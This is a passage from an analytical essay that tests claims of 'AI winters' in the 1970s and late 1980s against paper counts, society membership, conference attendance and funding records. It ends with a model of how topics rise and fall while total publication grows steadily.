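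Recent totals also include fraudulent papers from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship. NCSES cites an estimate that the mills' output doubles every 1.5 years. Fraudulent papers may also inflate AI's share, since Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in most fields, though not in computer science, journals retract papers using AI methods more often than other papers.

AI publishing is growing faster outside computer science than within it. Using Web of Science, Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. They made up 6.8 percent of all papers in those sciences, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. The CSIRO figures show this shift already under way between 2015 and 2021, when AI's share rose by half in computer science, from 17.1 to 25.7 percent, but roughly quadrupled in physics and astronomy, from 1.7 to 7.0 percent.

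Counts that cover every field are larger. Bianchini and colleagues found about 40,000 AI papers in Scopus for 2000 and more than 600,000 for 2024, over twice Stanford HAI's figure for computer science that year. Their count grew by about 12 percent a year. Many of these papers may apply AI rather than develop it. Among the papers from 2024 whose authors acknowledged using a supercomputer, almost 15 percent applied AI to a problem in another field, while 4 percent were meant to improve AI itself.

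## Did AI research shrink in the 1970s?

The best-known argument against a first AI winter comes from Thomas Haigh's December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. Haigh used membership figures, attendance at one conference and the frequency of a phrase in books. He concluded that there was no broadly based AI winter in the 1970s, but called the figures only a first step. He hadn't counted papers, and only guessed that they would show steady growth too.

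### Members, delegates and books

Membership in SIGART, the ACM's interest group for AI, grew faster after the 1973 Lighthill report than before it. It roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. That is about 19 percent a year before the report and 23 percent a year after it, during what people usually describe as the worst of the first AI winter. The ACM as a whole was levelling off, growing by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, or under 5 percent a year. SIGART's share of ACM members rose from at most one in 41 in 1969 to one in eleven in 1978.

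Not all members were necessarily researchers. A few years later the group's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and "a diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" who thought AI might be relevant to them. Some of the new members surely belonged to this diffuse set. But membership rose 2.8-fold, so the number of members doing AI research could have fallen only if their share of the membership dropped by almost two thirds in five years, which seems very unlikely. If 80 percent of members did research in 1973, for example, fewer than 29 percent could have been doing so in 1978.

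SIGART was also young, and a new society can grow for years just by signing up people who already work in the field. But that kind of growth normally slows as fewer people remain to join, whereas SIGART's growth sped up.

The comparison with the ACM makes SIGART's growth look more impressive than it was, because computing was growing much faster than the ACM. American universities awarded about 20 percent more computer science degrees each year during the 1970s. SIGART's membership grew by about 21 percent a year from 1969 to 1978, so it roughly held steady relative to the number of new graduates.

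Haigh's conference figure comes from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, which compares the nearly 1,000 people who registered for the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) with the ten pioneers at Dartmouth in 1956. That is growth of about 25 percent a year, but two figures 21 years apart can't show whether attendance peaked in 1973 and then fell. Attendance figures for the decade's other IJCAI meetings would help settle this, but Haigh doesn't give them. Still, the field had not collapsed, since it could bring together nearly 1,000 people three years into the supposed winter.

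The frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's scanned books stopped rising for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. This is nearly the reverse of the standard story, in which the mid-1960s are a golden age. But authors also use the phrase when they attack AI, and Haigh mentions a series of books that did so. "Cybernetics" and "automata" became much less common in the 1970s, so part of the rise may reflect a change in fashionable vocabulary. The Google data are good evidence that people kept writing about AI, but they could have done so even if researchers were losing their jobs.

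Haigh adds in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977 and that the subject became a normal part of the computer science curriculum. But all eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, so the people who defined the subject still came from very few places.

### The elite laboratories

Haigh argues that people remember a winter because the cuts hit the elite laboratories whose researchers later wrote the histories. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites an estimate that groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 percent of the money that ARPA and the Air Force granted for AI research from 1964 to 1974. These groups therefore had the most to lose from the 1973 law restricting ARPA to military work.

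Their researchers were also the field's most prominent speakers. At the 1977 IJCAI, six of the nine invited papers came from Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of those students.

The cuts are also harder to dismiss because funding was so concentrated. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, so a cut at three universities could remove a large part of the world's AI budget. The effect on research would depend on how much of the world's AI research those universities produced.

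Suppose the elite laboratories wrote 40 of every 100 AI papers in 1973, and over the next five years their output fell by a quarter while other researchers' output grew by 15 percent a year. The total would still rise from 100 to about 151, and the elite share would fall from 40 to 20 percent. Researchers at the elite laboratories would accurately remember a bust at their own institutions. The 40 percent is invented because Haigh gives no breakdown by institution.

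The size of the American cuts is uncertain too. Drawing on work by James Fleck, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes cuts to AI funding in Britain, mainly for robotics, followed by cuts to robotics in the United States and pressure from ARPA for research with a military mission. The American cuts affected Shakey, a mobile robot project at the research institute SRI. Robots are expensive, so cutting robotics probably saved a lot of money per paper lost, and a large fall in funding might have caused only a small fall in publications.

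Haigh made the same argument in January 2026 on a TWiT podcast, *Welcome to the Pitt*. According to TWiT, Haigh's research shows that the elite laboratories faced a funding "frost" while membership and conference attendance grew and AI research spread internationally.

### The paper counts

The best evidence for Haigh's guess is Muehlhauser and Sinick's count of AI papers, based on Microsoft's subject headings. The number of papers at least doubled every five years from 1965, so researchers published at least four times as many in 1980 as in 1970.

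If output had fallen by 10 percent in two of the years after the 1974 cuts, it would have had to grow by 35 percent in each of the other three years to reach its 1980 level. The expert systems boom had barely begun by then.

Fiala and colleagues note sudden changes in computer science publishing in their Web of Science data in the 1980s, after 2000 and after 2006, but none in the 1970s. This is weak evidence against a decline, since a fall from 200 papers to 150 would be easy to overlook in a series that climbs to thousands a year. The smooth curve that Li and colleagues fitted to engineering papers has the same problem.

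In the series by Castro-Torres and colleagues, AI's share of papers peaked in the late 1960s. This hints at a first AI winter, but the share can fall even if the number of AI papers doesn't, and the peak is based on few abstracts.

### AI's share of computer science

The figures hardest to reconcile with Haigh's account come from CSIRO. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that AI made up 3.7 percent of computer science papers in 1970 but only 1.9 percent in 1980, before rising to 6.9 percent in 1990. They repeat the usual account of a first AI winter, which they date from 1974 to 1981, but don't connect it with the decline between 1970 and 1980.

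The share fell by almost half, so the number of AI papers in computer science would have fallen unless the total number of computer science papers nearly doubled. Hajkowicz and colleagues don't report how fast that total grew, so the table shows what their shares would imply for the number of AI papers at different growth rates.

| Growth of computer science papers per year, 1970–1980 | Change in the number of AI papers in computer science over the decade |
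|---|---|
| 5.5% (long-run rate for the physical and technical sciences) | −12% |
| 6.9% | no change |
| 10% | +33% |
| 20% (growth of US computer science degrees) | +218% |

The number of AI papers could have fallen only if computer science grew by less than 6.9 percent a year. That would be surprisingly slow for a new discipline whose number of graduates was growing sixfold.

AI may nevertheless have lost ground because it was doing badly, and Haigh's column contains some support for this. Four of the first ten people to win the Turing Award worked on AI, but after 1975 it was 19 years before another AI researcher won, and nine theoretical computer scientists won in that time. Theorists were also showing that many of AI's central problems were NP-complete or worse, which roughly means that nobody knew a method that would solve every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers choosing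 a subject in 1975 had good reasons to prefer theory. In the CSIRO figures, AI's share also fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percent in decision sciences, the field with the highest share after computer science.

Or AI research may have grown while the rest of computing grew faster. Haigh names networking, databases and graphics among the areas that gained prominence over time. If computer science papers grew by 20 percent a year, AI papers could have grown by 12 percent a year and still lost almost half their share over the decade. The other CSIRO figures fit this explanation fairly well. Between 1970 and 1980, AI's share rose in 12 of 26 broad fields, including engineering, mathematics and psychology, and fell in only three. A general loss of interest in AI should have reduced the share in more of them. Most of these shares are tiny, though, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent may be largely due to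 rounding.

If the explanation and the Microsoft count are both right, AI papers quadrupled while their share fell from 3.7 to 1.9 percent. Computer science papers would then have had to grow nearly eightfold in ten years, or by about 23 percent a year. That rate is a little faster than the growth in degrees, so it isn't absurd. But the two counts define AI differently, which may explain part of the gap.

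The fall could also be an artefact of the early records. The CSIRO fields depend on where a paper appeared, and there were few computing journals in 1970. If the database held 2,000 computer science papers from that year, AI's 3.7 percent would be 74 papers, and removing a single conference volume with 37 of them would cut the share to 1.9 percent. Chance is a less likely cause, because with 2,000 papers it would typically move the share by only about 0.4 percentage points.

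The search phrases may also have contributed, since OECD analysts derived them from modern papers. According to Haigh, AI researchers in the 1970s turned increasingly to knowledge representation, or how to store facts about the world in a form that programs can use. Modern phrases may match papers on pattern recognition from 1970 better than papers on knowledge representation from 1980. If so, the search missed a larger fraction of AI papers at the end of the decade than at the start.

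AI's share probably fell mainly because the rest of computing grew rapidly, since that explanation requires the fewest assumptions. But one figure from each end of the decade isn't enough to tell whether the share fell steadily, dropped after 1974, or was unusually high in 1970. Counting the papers published each year from 1965 to 1985 in the same list of journals would help show which happened.

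### Britain after Lighthill

The case for a winter is strongest in Britain. In *Brain boxes* (2025), Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, calls the Lighthill report's impact "seismic" and writes that funding for basic AI research "dried up quickly as a result". He gives no figures of his own and does not discuss those in Haigh's column, published two years earlier.

Haigh doubts that the report, an attack on one controversial laboratory, caused funding to collapse in other countries. He says the Science Research Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, also found that the Council had steered the supposedly independent inquiry from the start.

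Michie's laboratory had begun to break up before Lighthill wrote his report. The psychologist Richard Gregory left in 1970, after getting money from the Medical Research Council for a new laboratory in Bristol. Those who remained argued over administrative work and competed for computers. The university considered moving the group led by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a former theoretical chemist, to a separate department.

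Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill and left for Sussex in 1974. Bushell credits him with later work on computer vision that laid the groundwork for much of today's image recognition. He held a Royal Society professorship until 1988, so he didn't depend on the Council for his post. The break-up of the Edinburgh group moved his research to Sussex but didn't end it.

Counting only papers labelled AI could also exaggerate the British decline. Longuet-Higgins coined the term "cognitive science" in his response to the report and preferred to be known as a cognitive scientist, so such a count might omit much of his later work.

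Lighthill denied that his report had done any harm. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, he claimed that the changes after it "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Neither Lighthill nor Michie, who was still complaining about the report in the 1980s, was a neutral witness. Also in 1982, the computer scientist Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. This suggests that the centre had survived and was worth building on, but was short of people and equipment.

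A count of papers from British institutions from 1968 to 1982 would be much better evidence than any of these recollections. It would need to include cognitive science and follow the people who left Edinburgh. World totals can't replace it. If British researchers wrote a tenth of the world's AI papers and their output halved, the world total would fall by 5 percent, which is less than five months of growth at 15 percent a year. Britain could therefore have had a severe AI winter that doesn't show up in any series discussed so far.

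### Neural networks after 1969

Neural network research did shrink. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, had developed the perceptron, a neural network that learned to classify images. Minsky and Papert's 1969 book proved that simple perceptrons had severe limits. Olazaran writes that activity in the field then fell to "its minimum levels", and that the few people who continued were far from the main centres of AI.

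Minsky boasted about the book's effect in an interview published in 1981. He said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those", and that ten years had then passed without another significant one. His figure for the earlier papers comes from memory rather than a count. But Olazaran names a dozen researchers who kept working on neural networks and related topics in the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain, and describes important results from the decade. Europe also became relatively more important than in the 1960s.

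The decline doesn't match the usual dates of the first AI winter. Olazaran places the crisis of early neural networks in the mid-1960s, before the book appeared and long before Lighthill's report or the 1973 law. Early neural network machines relied partly on analog electronics, which represent numbers as continuous voltages, and by about 1965 digital computers were displacing analog ones. Digital computers suited symbolic AI, and its leading laboratories had ARPA money to buy them.

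The book's proofs applied only to perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections. Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block pointed out in 1970 that the abilities of networks with more layers were "still mostly unexplored". People nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. In a later article, Olazaran argues that this interpretation took hold because symbolic AI was becoming established and its proponents needed to justify its position. On this account, neural networks lost out to symbolic AI, and a general shortage of money had little to do with it.

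Some of the work also moved out of AI. Olazaran describes researchers retreating towards neuroscience and psychology, where they used neural networks to study memory and the wiring of the brain. This move would lower counts of AI papers even where the research continued.

Cardon and colleagues used Web of Science to compare the influence of the two approaches from 1935 to 2005. They collected about 65,500 publications on symbolic AI and 106,300 on neural networks, then calculated the ratio between the numbers of works cited in each group. Symbolic AI took the lead on this measure in the 1960s and kept it until the early 1990s. This confirms that neural networks lost influence relative to symbolic AI, but the ratio can't show how many neural network papers researchers published in 1975, or whether research on the two approaches combined grew.

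### Which claims survive

AI research probably didn't shrink worldwide in the 1970s. The membership figures and the Microsoft count both point to growth. Curious subscribers may have inflated SIGART's membership, and later changes in the database could have distorted the paper count, but neither problem would have affected the other source. For research to have shrunk, both sources would have to be badly wrong in the same direction.

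It is harder to say whether growth slowed. SIGART grew faster after 1973 than before, but no paper count with yearly figures allows the same comparison. The number of papers could have grown by 25 percent a year in the late 1960s and only 15 percent a year in the late 1970s, and the five-year figures would still show it at least doubling in each period.

AI's share of computer science probably did shrink, at least by the CSIRO definition, but AI research itself could still have been growing fast. Elite American laboratories and British robotics did lose funding, as accounts of the period claim, although without yearly budgets nobody can say how much. Neural network research also shrank, starting several years before the supposed winter.

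Haigh's title, *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, is therefore right about the field as a whole but not about every part of it. A winter limited to particular laboratories, one country and research on neural networks could still have slowed progress, especially since neural networks later became the basis of modern AI.

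## Did AI research shrink after 1987?

Thomas Haigh denies that AI had a general winter in the 1970s but accepts that one began in the late 1980s. In Communications of the ACM, he describes how a government-funded bubble in expert systems burst and left AI in a two-decade slump. His evidence mostly concerns attention to AI, such as mentions in books, conference attendance and prizes. He adds that the decline in discussion probably understates how well AI held up in teaching and research. Most counts of AI papers rose in those years.

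| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | 1986 to about 1999 | Fell sharply |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | 1980s peak to 2010 | Fell by more than two thirds |
| "Expert systems" in books | Late 1980s peak to 2010 | Fell faster still |
| Turing Awards for AI | 1995 to 2010 | None |
| Papers at a conference on deployed AI systems | 1989 to 1996 | Fell from 30 to 18 |
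| Papers submitted to the AAAI conference | 1986 to 1990 | Rose from 817 to 926 |
| AI papers in Microsoft's database (MIRI) | 1985 to 1995 | At least doubled every five years |
| AI's share of computer science papers (CSIRO) | 1990 to 2000 | Rose from 6.9 to 12.4 percent |
| South Korean AI publications and funding | Late 1980s and early 1990s | Rose steadily |
| AI in the ACM's model curriculum | 1978 to 1991 | Went from an elective to a subject for all students |

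### Conference attendance

Haigh reports in a later column in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak, bottomed out around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. The data probably come from Stanford's AI Index. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) has a chart of attendance from 1984 to 2018 at seven large conferences. AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general, and the other five specialise in machine learning, computer vision or robotics.

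This series has gaps because AI Index (2017) got the numbers from the organisers, many of whom had no records for some years or could give only estimates. Most of the conferences had existed since the 1980s, but each appears in the chart only for the years with a recorded figure. If the specialised conferences are missing in 1986 and present in 1999, attendance fell by more than the total suggests. If they are missing in both years, the total covers only the two general conferences, and people may have gone to other conferences instead.

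The peak year is also uncertain, because IJCAI met only every second year and skipped 1986. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* fills each gap with the average attendance of the meetings before and after. For example, if 6,000 people had attended in 1985 and 4,000 in 1987, the report would add 5,000 to the total for 1986. Leaving the gaps empty would make the total rise and fall with IJCAI's schedule, especially as the AAAI held no conference of its own in 1985. It's safer to say that attendance peaked in the mid-1980s.

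Attendance at the AAAI's meetings fell only slightly at first. By the AAAI's count, paid attendance dropped about 6 percent, from 5,400 in Philadelphia in 1986 to just under 5,100 in Seattle in 1987. Jeffrey Stone, who reported on the Seattle meeting, attributed the drop mainly to competition from IJCAI, which met in Milan a few weeks later.

Most of these people weren't there to present research. The AAAI accepted 187 papers in 1986, so even if every paper had three authors and all of them came, they would have been only about a tenth of the crowd. Bruce Buchanan, the association's secretary-treasurer from 1986 to 1992, recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005) that the expert systems boom raised attendance for enough years to earn the AAAI a substantial income, with help from trade shows. Attendance could have halved without the loss of a single author, so the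 fall is good evidence that companies lost interest but weak evidence that researchers did.

### Books and prizes

According to Haigh's Google Ngram chart, mentions of AI as a share of the scanned text fell by more than two-thirds between their peak and 2010. If the amount of text grew over that period, the number of mentions fell by a smaller fraction.

A bigger problem is that the frequency was still falling in 2010, more than ten years after conference attendance bottomed out and 17 years after the second winter ended, by the shorter dating. By this measure, the winter was deepest just before deep learning took off. The researchers behind deep learning had been using other names for their work, so the chart shows how unpopular the term "artificial intelligence" had become, not how much research people were doing.

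The Turing Awards are hard to interpret as evidence of a decline in AI research. Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy won in 1994 for work in AI, and the next sixteen awards went to people in other areas, such as databases, cryptography and networking. But no AI researcher won from 1976 through 1993 either, a gap that was two years longer and included the whole expert systems boom. If the awards tracked the state of AI research, AI researchers should have won several in the 1980s.

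Chance could also explain much of the later gap. AI made up roughly a tenth of computer science by the MIRI count. If it had a one in ten chance of winning each year, the probability of sixteen years without a prize would be

0.9^16 = 0.19

or about one in five. The prize also comes long after the work. Judea Pearl, who ended the gap in 2011, won for developing a way for programs to reason with probabilities. Pearl began that work in the mid-1980s and published the main book on it in 1988, a year into the supposed winter. The gap tells us what the committees of 1995 to 2010 admired, which is a matter of prestige. It says little about what AI researchers were producing at the time.

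### Papers at the AAAI's conferences

Submissions are a better measure of research than attendance, because somebody has to do the work and write it up. AAAI's 1986 conference received 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984, and its 1990 conference received 926, according to the organisers' introductions (AAAI, 2023). The 1990 organisers said they had needed the largest programme committee ever because of the "continuing growth of research activity".

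The organisers' figures show growth in submissions three years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, though organisers would be unlikely to announce a decline in the preface to their own proceedings. Growth slowed from about 41 percent a year between 1984 and 1986 to about 3 percent a year between 1986 and 1990. Competition from newer conferences, including one the AAAI had started for applications, may explain some of the slowdown. And if papers trail funding by two to four years, 1990 is too early to show the full effect of cuts made in 1988 or 1989. Submissions for 1991 to 1996 would be a much better test.

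The conference's 1990 committee accepted 161 papers, 14 percent fewer than in 1986, although researchers had submitted 13 percent more. The acceptance rate fell from 23 to 17 percent. Counting only this conference's published papers would therefore suggest that the field was shrinking, when the committee had become more selective.

The AAAI's newer conference, Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI), began in 1989 and at first accepted only papers about systems already in use. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counted its papers up to 1996, after which the rules changed. His counts are among the few yearly figures that cover the second AI winter.

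| Year | Papers at IAAI | Papers with "expert" in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 |

The number of papers fell by almost half between 1989 and 1993. This fits a bust among the companies that built and bought such systems. However, the organisers of the first conference could choose from everything that companies had built in earlier years, so the 1989 count may have been unusually high. From 1990 to 1993 the number fell only from 22 to 16, and with counts this small, that could be due to chance. The organisers may also have wanted a shorter programme.

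The titles suggest that practitioners gave up on expert systems more slowly than researchers did. "Expert" appears in 29 percent of the titles from 1989 to 1991 and in 19 percent of those from 1992 to 1996. Senator writes that expert systems had by then disappeared from the titles at the AAAI's main research conference.

### Counts from the databases

Yearly counts of AI papers from 1985 to 2000 in two independent databases would settle much of the argument, but each of the main databases has a weakness in this period. Web of Science changed its coverage of proceedings and abstracts around 1990, which could hide a fall. The Scopus series from Shoham and colleagues shows AI papers increasing eightfold and computer science papers sixfold between 1996 and 2017, but it starts after the second winter had ended by its shorter dating.

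The MIRI count does cover the years after 1987. It doubled from 1985 to 1990 and again from 1990 to 1995, which is the best evidence that research didn't shrink, although the five-year intervals could hide a short dip.

The CSIRO figures from Hajkowicz and colleagues also suggest that AI research grew. AI's share of computer science papers rose by 80 percent between 1990 and 2000. The number of AI papers could have fallen over the decade only if the total number of computer science papers had shrunk by more than 44 percent, which nobody suggests. AI's share did grow more slowly than in the 1980s, at about 6 percent a year compared with 14 percent, so there may have been a winter in the weaker sense of slower growth.

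Some of the increase may come from better records. AI's share rose in 25 of the 26 broad fields in the CSIRO data during the 1990s and stayed the same in the other, veterinary science. AI may really have been spreading everywhere, but adding abstracts to the database would produce the same pattern.

Physics offers a rough check. AI's share of papers in physics and astronomy rose from 0.6 to 0.8 percent, or by a third. Suppose that physicists' real use of AI didn't change and that better records caused the whole increase. If records improved by the same amount in computer science, AI's real share there still rose by about 35 percent:

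(12.4 / 6.9) / (0.8 / 0.6) = 1.35

The physics figures are so small that, because of rounding, the true answer could be anywhere from 16 to 56 percent. The check would also fail if computer science records improved more than physics records. Still, better records probably explain only part of the rise.

### South Korea and the classroom

Haigh warns that the decline in discussion may not reflect what happened outside the United States and Britain. He gives the example of South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Y. Shin.

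Korea is a good counter-example to a worldwide winter. Korean researchers didn't lose funding, so their case doesn't show that research can survive such a loss. If anything, it supports the view that the number of papers depends on funding. It also means that the world total could have risen while output fell in the United States, where most of the stories about the winter come from. Yearly counts for each country would show whether this happened, but the regional figures in the 2018 AI Index begin in 1998.

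AI's place in university teaching improved too. The ACM's first model curriculum, from 1968, recommended a course on AI only for master's students and for undergraduates concentrating on theory. In 1978 it became an elective. In 1988 a task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science, and a 1991 curriculum made it one of ten areas for all students to cover. AI got nine hours of lectures, the same as databases.

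Committees like these tend to recognise subjects that are already established, so the decisions of 1988 and 1991 may reflect the boom more than anything that happened after it. Universities also didn't have to follow the recommendations. Haigh recalls that when he studied computer science at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, four AI academics taught a specialised degree and supervised both postdocs and funded doctoral students. None had enormous grants, and he felt he was learning "a well-established body of techniques". His account covers only one department, but he would probably have noticed if the field had been collapsing.

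### Why attention fell while papers rose

An ordinary delay between funding cuts and publication doesn't explain much of why paper counts didn't fall after 1987, though it is the simplest explanation. If funders cut AI in 1988, the number of papers should have fallen between about 1990 and 1992, but the MIRI count doubles from 1990 to 1995.

The downturn may have had a slower effect. Haigh says that grants for AI became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and postdocs. A student who couldn't start in 1990 would otherwise have begun publishing a few years later and might have continued for decades, so the number of lost papers would grow over time. This could explain why growth in the MIRI count slowed after 1995. But AI's share of computer science stayed about the same in those figures, and a shortage of students specific to AI should have lowered it. Yearly counts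 of doctorates in AI and in other branches of computing would be a more direct test.

Unlike students, established professors kept their salaries when their grants ended, and Haigh has seen no sign that universities dropped their AI courses. If established professors wrote most of the papers, output could have held up for years after the grants ended. Tracking the later papers of people who published in the mid-1980s would test this.

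The bust may also have mainly affected companies. This fits the attendance figures and the decline at IAAI, although the companies took a long time to disappear. Senator names four leading expert systems firms. None of them exists today, but all four lasted beyond 1993. Carnegie Group and Inference were sold in 1998 and 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. The chair of the 1990 AAAI conference still worked for Symbolics, which made Lisp machines.

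If companies bore most of the damage, papers by their employees should have become rarer while papers from universities kept increasing. Papers list their authors' employers, so comparing the AAAI proceedings of 1986 and 1996 would be enough for a first look. The 2018 AI Index counts corporate papers separately, but again only from 1998.

At the same time, researchers were moving to specialised conferences. Two general meetings dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s there were about a dozen conferences, on subjects such as robots and computer vision. The main neural network conference, now called NeurIPS, started in 1987. A data mining conference began in 1995 with the AAAI's sponsorship and became independent in 1999. AI Index collected attendance for 15 conferences, but the data mining conference isn't one of them, so anyone who left AAAI for it would count as a loss to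 AI. Individual attendance lists would show how many people did this, but even yearly totals for the missing conferences would help.

Some research continued under other names. Senator writes that researchers avoided the term "AI" in their proposals and used phrases such as "machine intelligence" or "decision support". Funders also began to favour specific applications, such as image understanding and language processing, over general approaches to AI. Renaming helps explain why the term "AI" disappeared from books while similar work continued, but it can't explain why the number of AI papers rose, since it should have lowered any count that depends on the label.

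AI also came to include more subjects, which would have had the opposite effect. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, recalls that the young field had attacked and excluded pattern recognition, neural networks and "even probability theory", but had since become more open. Once papers on these subjects counted as AI, the total could rise without any additional research.

The CSIRO search uses modern phrases, so it counts machine learning papers as AI in every year. The Lens, the database that CSIRO used, is open to outside researchers, who could repeat the search for each year from 1985 to 2000, once with phrases from symbolic AI and once with phrases from machine learning. If the number of symbolic AI papers fell while the number of machine learning papers rose, CSIRO's combined count would hide a bust in what people then called AI.

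For now, the most likely account is that companies and the public lost interest in AI while university researchers kept publishing more each year, though their output probably grew more slowly than during the boom. The attendance and AAAI figures fit this account best, and it can be true without any of the databases being badly wrong. How symbolic AI fared on its own is much less certain.

### Was a winter ever a claim about papers?

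Defenders of the boom-and-bust account can object that an AI winter doesn't require a fall in publications. Wikipedia's *AI winter* defines a winter as a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research, and the definition doesn't mention output. By this definition, researchers could have published twice as many papers in 1993 as in 1987 and still have been in a winter.

There is good evidence that confidence was low. *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005) describes 1993 to 1995 as a time of "identity challenges", when the euphoria of the mid-1980s had gone and people in the field still worried about an AI winter. Paper counts can't show that these worries were unfounded.

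But many accounts suggest that research itself declined, along with funding and confidence, and paper counts are a fair test of that claim. *AI winter*, a popular history on the website History of Data Science, places innovation in the summers and mentions only reduced interest and funding in the winters, which implies that little was invented then. Among researchers, Hajkowicz and colleagues say that earlier booms in AI "activity" ended in busts, and they consider whether the use of AI in research might now fall as far as it has risen. Their own figures show no such bust in the 1990s.

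The word "interest" is ambiguous as well. If it means interest among investors and journalists, a winter clearly followed the expert systems boom. If it also includes researchers' interest, the 926 papers submitted to the AAAI in 1990 are evidence against a winter, at least in that year.

Even the claim that research funding fell needs better evidence. The collapse of the market for Lisp machines and DARPA's retreat from its Strategic Computing Initiative are well documented, but they don't show how much total research funding changed. Senator says that it fell significantly but gives no amounts. He also reports that funders moved money from general AI to vision, language and planning. If so, a budget line called "AI" could have shrunk while researchers in the field received about as much as before. Adding up yearly grants from DARPA and the National Science Foundation across all of these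 subjects from 1985 to 2000 would show whether total funding fell or was only relabeled.

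## Steady totals and sudden changes of subject

The total number of AI papers can change smoothly even while one subject collapses and another booms. Researchers who divide AI papers into topics have generally found much more abrupt change in individual topics than in the total, although some have also reported an AI winter that their data don't support.

### How staggered topics add up

In a hypothetical field, a new topic appears every five years. Only a few papers cover it at first, then interest surges, and then researchers gradually move to the next topic. Each topic is twice as large as the one before. The table shows the number of papers published in selected years.

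| Topic | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| E | 0 | 20 | 240 | 200 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 40 | 480 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

The total number of papers doubles every five years, growing 14.9 percent a year. But the number of papers on topic D increases twelvefold in five years and then falls by two thirds over the next ten, and the leading topic is different in every column.

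Other numbers would have worked just as well. Let p(j) be the number of papers on one topic j periods after it starts, let k number the topics, and let each topic be r times as large as the last. The total in period t is

N(t) = Σ_k r^k · p(t − k) = r^t · Σ_j p(j) · r^(−j)

The final sum is the same in every period, so the total grows by a factor of r each time, whatever the shape of p.

Many real fields have risen and fallen in roughly this way. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, analysed about 1.46 million arXiv papers from all subjects up to 2018, using the field labels that authors choose. The total doubled every six years, so they looked at each field's share of the year's papers. In 66 of the 72 fields they examined, the share followed a lopsided curve that climbs quickly and falls more slowly:

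share(t) ∝ exp(−z − exp(−z)), with z = (t − α) / β

Here α is the year of the peak and β sets the width.

The 72 fields weren't typical, though. Singh and colleagues started with 175 and kept only those with at least ten years of papers and a single peak that fell at least three years from either end of the data. This excluded fields that were still growing in 2018 and fields that faded and came back, as neural networks did. Because the total number of papers doubles every six years, a field that loses half its share in that time still produces as many papers as before.

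Chemistry shows a similar contrast over a shorter period. According to *Empirical analysis of recent temporal dynamics of research fields* (2022), the total number of chemistry publications grows much like that of the rest of science, while the 80 sections of a large chemistry database develop quite differently from one another.

How smoothly the total grows depends on how long topics last. Suppose each topic in the invented field follows the curve from Singh and colleagues. If papers on a topic stay above half their peak for about 12 years, the total stays within about 0.3 percent of steady growth. If they do so for only about 6 years, growth swings between roughly 1 and 30 percent a year. An analyst might well mistake the slow years for small AI winters, even though funding never changed.

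A steady total also depends on the next topic growing soon enough to offset the decline of older ones. Without topic F, the field would publish 360 papers in year 10 and 320 in year 15, a fall of 11 percent.

The total number of AI papers can stay steady while their topics change suddenly. Training researchers takes years, so the number of people able to write AI papers changes slowly, and those who stay in the field will keep writing about something. If they move to whatever looks promising, the total depends on the number of researchers, and the topics can change as fast as people can switch. The collapse of a topic would then reduce the total only if its researchers left AI or stopped publishing.

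### Language models and diffusion models

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) looked for sudden changes of subject in 80,814 papers accepted by five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. The conferences were ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). Together they accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, an increase of about 30 percent a year.

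Khanbayov and Kurban write that growth accelerated from 2022, which is true of the number of papers added each year. Percentage growth barely changed, from 29 percent a year between 2017 and 2022 to 31 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. Two topics grew rapidly in the later period: large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and now power chatbots, and diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

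| Topic | Earlier papers | Earlier share | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
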